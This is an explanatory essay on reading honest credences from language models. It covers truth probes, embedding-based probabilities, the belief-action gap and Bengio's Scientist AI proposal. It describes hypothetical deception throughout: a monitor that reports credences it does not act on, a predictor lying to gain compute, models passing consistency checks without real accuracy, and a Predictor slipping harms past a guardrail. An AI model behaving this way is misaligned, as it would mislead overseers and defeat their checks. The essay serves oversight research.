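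$$\bigl(1 - p^+ - p^-\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, a kind of collapse that coherence training can also cause in a model. Burns and colleagues reported that the probes' accuracy was often above 80%.

The second term also means that the outputs aren't credences. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.16, but the penalty falls to 0.0001 if it outputs 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. At best, the probe can find which statements a model accepts, but not how strongly it accepts them.

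Critics object that many features other than truth pass the same test. A probe that detected what most people believe would do well, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. So would a probe that output 1 for every sentence without the word "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. Philosophers who tried the method on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters found that some of their probes had learned to do this. Their probes had very low penalties but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. A probe that reverses every answer gets the same penalty, so the penalty can't distinguish truth from falsehood. Adding more rules of probability would exclude some of these features, but not a false distribution that obeys all the rules, like the pump system's.

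The method also needs more human input than it seems to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone still has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Probes trained on labelled facts, like those of Dies and colleagues, avoid the confusion between true and false, but Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels bring in outside information. That makes it harder to tell whether the probe's output is the model's belief or something the probe learned from the labels.

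Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tried to recover probabilities instead of yes/no beliefs in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025). They used 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5, each paired with a question about the opposite event. For every question, they took the embedding, the list of numbers in the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and trained a second network to compress it into ten numbers. They required that reversing the sign of the first number turn the embedding for an event into the one for its opposite. They read this number as log-odds, so reversing its sign turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$.

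The table shows the results on 480 new questions. Incoherence is the average distance of a pair's sum from 1, and error is the average squared distance from the true probability.

| Source of the probability | Incoherence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answer | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from the embedding | 0.038 | 0.101 |
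| Probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90, so there is little sign that the embedding contained better credences than the ones Gemma stated. The probe trained on true probabilities was nearly perfect on the training questions but useless on new ones.

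The rule for opposite events also does not determine how strong the credences are. If the log-odds for an event and its opposite sum to zero, they still do after we multiply both by five, which turns a probability of 0.60 into 0.88. So Zhu and colleagues had to choose the scale themselves. For dice, we can check the scale against the true probabilities, but we do not have those for most of the questions an overseer would ask.

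A system may not act on what its network represents, even when we read that representation correctly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes could often read the agent's situation from its internal activity at steps where it moved badly. In three described cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked, then chose it anyway. These cases don't look like deception, so a mismatch between report and action is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove lying. Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the average gap between its apparent beliefs and its actions by about 40%.

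### Which designs hide the warning signs?

Coherence can't show that a report is faithful. But Potash found that larger residuals tend to go with larger errors, so incoherence can still be a useful warning. The designs differ in whether an overseer sees this warning.

Repair removes the evidence of how incoherent a model's raw answers were. Projection gives our three bidders the same credences whether the raw answers were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2, or 0.733, 0.633 and 0.533, which add up to 1.9. An overseer who sees only the repaired credences can't tell mild incoherence from severe confusion. Repaired credences can also be misleading because they look consistent even when they are wrong. On the dice questions, dividing Gemma's answers by their sum removed nearly all the incoherence but none of the error. Keeping the raw answers and showing how far the repair moved them would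 take little effort and would let the overseer see the original incoherence.

Training removes contradictions before anyone can record them. An overseer can keep a copy of the model from before training, or reserve some consistency checks for testing, as Chandak and colleagues did with OpenForecaster. A check the model trained on is a poor warning sign, because the model may have learned to pass it without becoming more accurate.

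A model with built-in coherence may never produce a contradiction. If a constraint layer enforces the coherence, software can instead record how much probability the layer removes. That amount measures how badly the network broke the rule only if the layer was attached after training. A network trained with the layer learns to compensate for it, so the layer can remove a lot of probability even when nothing has gone wrong. In the earlier photo example, the layer removes 0.25 to produce the coherent credences of 0.5 for a cat and 0.8 for an animal.

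Defenders of explicit models can reply that an overseer doesn't need contradictions if they can inspect the assumptions. If the pump system had to answer from a probabilistic program, the program would contain a line giving the bearing a 10% chance of being worn. An engineer could compare that line with the maintenance records. A reader could also see that a program treats a copied report as independent evidence.

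This is a good reply when people can check the assumptions and the system uses the program to make its decisions. Otherwise the program is only a longer report, and the system could show the operator one program while ordering pumps some other way. The operator can prevent this by making the ordering software take its probability from the program and replace only pumps above 30%. The system then can't report 10% and still get the pump replaced. It could still put a false number in the program to change the decision, so someone has to check the numbers too. That is hard to do just by reading the program. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that language models often write programs that run without errors but are statistically wrong.

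## Would a predictor trained toward a Bayesian posterior be more honest?

Training a predictor toward a Bayesian posterior would give it less incentive to mislead than training it to imitate people or win their approval, but the case for trusting it rests on untested assumptions. The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The aim of Scientist AI is to avoid ever producing a system like the pump monitor, which reports one set of credences and acts on another.

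### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains the world without trying to change it. The AI would generate theories to explain its data, then use them to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version with four parts.

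**Contextualization** rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. Most sources become records that someone said something, with the author, place and date. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed this on its website in 2025. Only measurements, program outputs, proofs and hypotheses appear as plain factual statements.

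The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the distribution you get by conditioning a prior on all the records. The prior covers causal explanations of the world and favours short ones.

The Explainer generates possible hidden facts that could account for the records. When a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include X among these possible facts. The Predictor must then give X a probability, even if nobody has measured it. An ordinary text predictor, like the one that described a bridge as safe in formal texts and unsafe in casual ones, never has to give X itself a probability.

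**The guardrail** withholds an answer if the Predictor's estimates show that giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. For example, if answering would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would allow it.

### A coherent target, but no guarantee of coherent answers

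The posterior is a single joint distribution, so it is coherent. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, so it always penalizes incoherent answers. This also rules out the collapse in which a model avoids contradictions by answering 0.5 to everything. But they don't give a complete objective that meets this requirement.

In practice the network computes each answer separately, and Bengio and colleagues write that it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". Scientist AI's coherence therefore comes from training rather than being built in.

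Averaging over the Explainer's proposals is meant to bring the answers closer to coherence. If a user asks whether a bridge will close for repairs next year, the Explainer might propose that the cables have corroded. The system would then average the Predictor's answers with and without corrosion, weighted by how likely each case is, instead of relying on its direct answer. In a perfectly trained Predictor, the average would equal the direct answer. Potash tested ordinary language models for this property, partly with this design in mind.

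Averaging doesn't guarantee coherence either. If the user then asks whether the bridge will stay open, the Explainer might propose a different hidden fact, such as a cut in the repair budget. The two answers could conflict, as they can when a language model writes a new program for each question.

Even the target is coherent only in a limited sense. The framework builds in "not" and "and" but treats every sentence as a separate variable and doesn't handle other logical links directly. For example, "the box weighs one kilogram" and "the box weighs 2.2 pounds" are two variables, so the posterior has to learn the link between them from data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen because one shared meaning explains the records more briefly than two separate ones.

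### Removing the reward for misleading answers

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its prior, its data and its type of model, and not on the effects of those answers.

Ordinary language models fall short of this because they learn to imitate people, who sometimes deceive, and because later training rewards answers that users like. Rewarding accuracy can also go wrong if the reward covers future predictions. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Bengio explained that a predictor rewarded this way could gain by lying now. The lie might persuade people to give it more computing power, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

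Scientist AI would therefore train only on a fixed set of past records. Nobody may choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after they were deployed. The effects of its answers can enter the data for a later training run, but only as more records to explain. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers without preferring any of them.

Bengio and colleagues also express this neutrality as a symmetry. In a simplified version of their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor's forecast influences the direction, so forecasting a 75% chance of "right" makes "right" 75% likely. A Predictor steering the marker toward +5 would forecast a high chance of "right" at both −3 and +3. The symmetry rules this out, because a 75% forecast of "right" at −3 requires a 75% forecast of "left" at +3.

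But together those two forecasts push the marker back towards 0, which the symmetry allows. The symmetry rules out steering towards an outcome only if that outcome has an equally likely mirror image, and real harms may not have one. It's also a condition on training, so an imperfect Predictor can still violate it by accident.

### How unlikely is a dangerous Predictor?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated some harm could get its answers past it. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce one. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would still raise the risk of a specified harm above a limit set by the designer. Their main theorem is

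$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

We group randomly initialised networks by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If at most one network in a million is dangerous in each group, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in 1,000.

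The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the important question is whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In one example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

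The paper stresses that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one systematic flaw can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of Predictors underestimated the harm of flattery in general, the share making all 10,000 errors could be close to 1%. According to the paper's appendix, the argument is weaker if the training objective barely penalises harmful errors.

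The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that nothing in training favours harmful effects, so training could make dangerous Predictors more common only by coincidence. We can't compute either number directly. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so we can't estimate what share of good predictors are dangerous by sampling networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

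The argument also needs the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail, which the guardrail's rule doesn't ensure. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, all would pass a threshold of 0.5, but if the increases added up, they would take the risk from 0.1% to about 96%. Someone therefore has to check or limit the total increase over a whole deployment.

A simpler result doesn't need the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the guarded posterior is safe, the Predictor eventually is too. But every real Predictor will stop short of that point, so this result doesn't cover real Predictors.

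### Knowledge the Predictor doesn't put into words

A model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the challenge of getting a model to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Training on human answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn to give the answer a person would give, and nobody can supply labels based on the model's own information instead.

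Scientist AI is supposed to express hidden beliefs in ordinary sentences. The Predictor's credences in the Explainer's statements feed into its final answer, and training adjusts those credences according to how well the statements explain the data. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer should conflict with the Predictor's other probabilities and incur a penalty.

This goes further than a consistency check, because a false distribution like the pump monitor's would fit past maintenance records poorly, so training should correct it. For harms that have never happened, the correction must come from what the Predictor has learned about similar mechanisms in the past, and it will be weaker when there were few similar mechanisms to learn from.

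The reply also depends on the Predictor treating "X" as a claim about the world and not as "people generally believe X". Bengio and colleagues argue that facts explain more than people's beliefs do. For example, one fact about a chemical can account for measurements, textbooks and arguments in many languages, while a theory based only on what people say needs a separate explanation for each. This argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, because plenty of physical evidence contradicts the claim that it is flat, but less convincing for private motives or disputed history, where the data may consist almost entirely of people's claims.

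Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem isn't fully solved, because a network could contain beliefs that never appear as statements. They reply that a hidden goal would still have to appear in the explanations or in a long series of coordinated errors, so their argument again depends on the claim that such errors are rare.

### A wrong posterior, or a poor approximation

A predictor can report its posterior honestly and still be wrong if the posterior is mistaken. For example, Scientist AI could treat a copied report as independent evidence if its data didn't reveal the copying. The safety theorem wouldn't account for this error, because it measures risk by the posterior rather than the truth.

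Bengio and colleagues ask for a broad, neutral prior and for data that nobody has selected to produce a particular effect. Recording text as claims offers some protection against planted falsehoods, since a planted document proves only that someone wrote it. The researchers don't claim protection against attacks on the recording software or against someone who designs the prior to cause harm.

The posterior is also far too complicated to compute exactly, for reasons like those that make large sets of credences hard to check. The proposed remedy is a margin for error. If the Predictor is within 0.05 of the posterior, an answer of 0.10 means that the posterior lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the guardrail can act on the higher figure. However, Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the error to future work. They prove that answers much more confident than the posterior become rare as training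 continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask, which is the hardest thing to achieve.

### When an answer changes the outcome

Some predictions affect what they predict. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also see the answer. If the system announces 0.1, they stay away and 0.1 turns out to be right. If it announces 0.9, they invest and 0.9 turns out to be right. The system can't use accuracy to choose between the two answers, and by choosing one it influences her future.

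In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the AI could answer as if it had no effect on the world. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since the founder will read the answer. In the 2026 design, the system queries the Predictor about what would happen if a particular number were released, and releases a number only if it would still be right afterwards. If several numbers qualify, separate software selects one using a rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the number with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

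Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range. Suppose the startup's chance is 0.4 if the founder hears nothing, but announcing 0.4 would discourage investors until the chance settled at 0.1. The system would report "0.1 to 0.4". This follows from a fixed rule, but it leaves out 0.9, which would also come true if announced. A wider version of the rule includes every such answer and gives "0.1 to 0.9", from which the founder learns very little.

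### Outside criticism, and no trained Predictor yet

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 proposal, argues that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe how to build an AI agent that would find a cure. The guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if the designers had specified the relevant harm and the Predictor detected it. The safety theorem doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

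The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects. The 2026 design includes that assumption. The Predictor could also learn from experiments other people have run. Choosing new experiments is harder without agency, and Bengio and colleagues would leave it to people or to separate software that the guardrail checks.

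Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. A version as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components.

In November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed a non-technical overview, the 2025 proposal and an experiment in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity, but no trained Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first version would be "scrappy" and that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it. The guarantees require training from scratch, so adapting an existing language model would lose them. LawZero plans to try both approaches, starting with models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

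Even a small model would allow a direct test of the central idea. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities it gives to "X" and "someone claimed X" on subjects where the training data contain almost nothing but claims. If the model gave a popular myth a high probability in both forms, despite good evidence against it, it would have learned to predict what people say rather than what is true.
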